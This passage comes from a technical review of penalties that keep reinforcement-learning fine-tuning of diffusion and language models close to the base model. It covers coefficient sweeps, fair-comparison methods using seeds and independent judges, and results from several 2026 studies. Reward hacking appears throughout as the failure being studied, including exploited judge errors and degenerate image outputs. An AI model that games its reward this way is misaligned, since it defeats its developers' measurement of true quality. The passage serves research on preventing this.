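Without a reliable rule, developers choose the coefficient by trial and error. In 2024 this was expensive, and a coefficient that worked for one model could be wrong for another. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL on the reward models PickScore and HPSv2, trying eight KL coefficients from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced high-quality images at a coefficient of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4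 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Mapping one curve of reward against diversity took eight runs, or 256 GPU-hours, and each new combination of model and reward needed its own curve. The penalty summed the squared differences between the two networks' outputs, without the noise-dependent weights of the exact KL formula. The two models also used different samplers, so the same coefficient may not have had the same effect on both.

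Jena and colleagues proposed adjusting the trade-off after training instead. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, blends the outputs of the base and fine-tuned networks at each sampling step, shifting from mostly the base network to mostly the fine-tuned one. Changing the blending schedule gives a range of trade-offs from a single training run, but generation requires running both networks. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, participants found the blended images more diverse and of higher quality than those from unpenalised training, but did not compare them with images from KL-penalised training.

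Sweeps have become faster since then. Passaro and colleagues report that their method was 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO at reaching a GenEval score of 0.95. Adaptive coefficients have also made the initial choice less critical. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ADRPO's rule as a direct replacement for the fixed coefficient in GRPO or reward-weighted training. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), adding an adaptive KL penalty to DiffusionNFT reduced the blank white backgrounds that came with reward hacking, while the reward stayed high.

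Tuning is still necessary, however. ADRPO has a base coefficient and a clipping range to tune, and Passaro and colleagues have to tune the weight of their extra reward together with the velocity coefficient. The best coefficient also depends on the task, since their velocity penalty needed a lower coefficient for GenEval than for text accuracy.

### What a fair comparison needs

An invented example shows why comparing single runs is misleading. Suppose a researcher trains a model with two penalties, A and B, at four coefficients each, and measures how much of the base model's output survives:

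| Proxy reward | Coverage with A | Coverage with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

At every level of reward, A preserves more coverage than B. But researchers who tested A only at its weakest coefficient and B only at its strongest would measure a coverage of 0.25 for A and 0.40 for B, and might conclude that B is the better safeguard. Testing A only at its strongest and B only at its weakest would make B look better at raising the reward. The comparison of polynomial orders on FLUX with one trained step has the same weakness.

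A fair comparison needs a coefficient sweep for every penalty, including the baseline, with the same computing budget for each. Researchers can then compare the penalties at the same reward, preferably at several reward levels, because the ranking may change from one level to another.

Comparing penalties also requires several random seeds. When Passaro and colleagues trained on text accuracy with only a velocity penalty, runs with coefficients of 2, 4 and 5 reached a score of 0.96 on all three seeds, but runs with a coefficient of 3 did not. A stricter penalty should not make a high reward easier to reach, so the failure at 3 was probably chance. With one seed per setting, a researcher could have mistaken it for a real effect. Passaro and colleagues treat two results as tied when their averages differ by no more than the larger of the two standard deviations.

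Finally, the judge of true reward should not be used in training or to choose the coefficient or the checkpoint. Picking the best of 20 runs by a judge's score is a form of optimisation, and it favours runs that exploit the judge's errors. The judge should also be as unrelated to the proxy as possible. Passaro and colleagues, for example, exclude from their comparison any score that uses an encoder related to the reward's. They also do not count ImageReward or PickScore as measures of reward hacking, because neither detects mode collapse.

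### Head-to-head studies from 2026

Na and colleagues made the widest direct comparison of penalties. They trained the language model Gemma-2B with each of seven penalties on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue. They tuned each penalty's coefficient and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with those of the KL-trained model. GPT-4 also graded the dialogue models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions.

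| Penalty | Summaries: wins against KL | Dialogue: wins against KL | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | – | – | 4.00 |
| Forward KL | 4.0% | 56.4% | 4.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.4% | 42.4% | 4.20 |
| α-divergence (between the two KLs) | 30.4% | 52.4% | 4.26 |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% | 4.07 |
| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% | 4.14 |
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% | 4.27 |

Only the Wasserstein penalty beat KL on both tasks. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL on summaries and much worse on dialogue, yet the chi-squared dialogue model scored higher than the KL one on MT-Bench. The ranking therefore depends on both the task and the evaluation used. The Wasserstein penalty also worked over a wide range of coefficients, while training with the f-divergences was stable only in narrow ranges.

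Each win rate comes from five rounds of 50 prompts, so it has a standard error of about three percentage points. That figure does not include variation between training runs. On the larger Gemma-7B, the Wasserstein penalty won 53.2% of comparisons with KL, which is about one standard error above an even split.

The f-divergences may also have done badly because of how the penalty entered training. For each token, Na and colleagues subtract β · f(w)/w from the reward, where w is the factor by which fine-tuning has changed the token's probability. PPO normally ignores the reward's dependence on w, so following the true gradient would require subtracting β · f′(w) instead. For KL the two expressions differ only by a constant, which has no effect on average. For forward KL they can point in opposite directions. If a token's probability has halved, the formula subtracts 1.39β from its reward,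 which makes the token even rarer, whereas the true gradient would make it more common. The Wasserstein token penalties already give the correct gradient. If PPO was used in the normal way, only two of the seven penalties in the table, KL and Wasserstein, were implemented correctly.

Ackermann and colleagues compared fewer penalties but tuned each one separately for every model size. On AlpacaFarm, the replies beat the reference replies at these rates:

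| Model size | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final replies. This makes it a consistent stand-in for the true reward, but the results do not show which replies people would prefer. Neither this study nor the one by Na and colleagues compares the penalties at matched proxy reward.

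For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process with three different starting models and reward models. The gradient penalty performed clearly better when the reward model was weak. Reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model, where there was less reward hacking to prevent.
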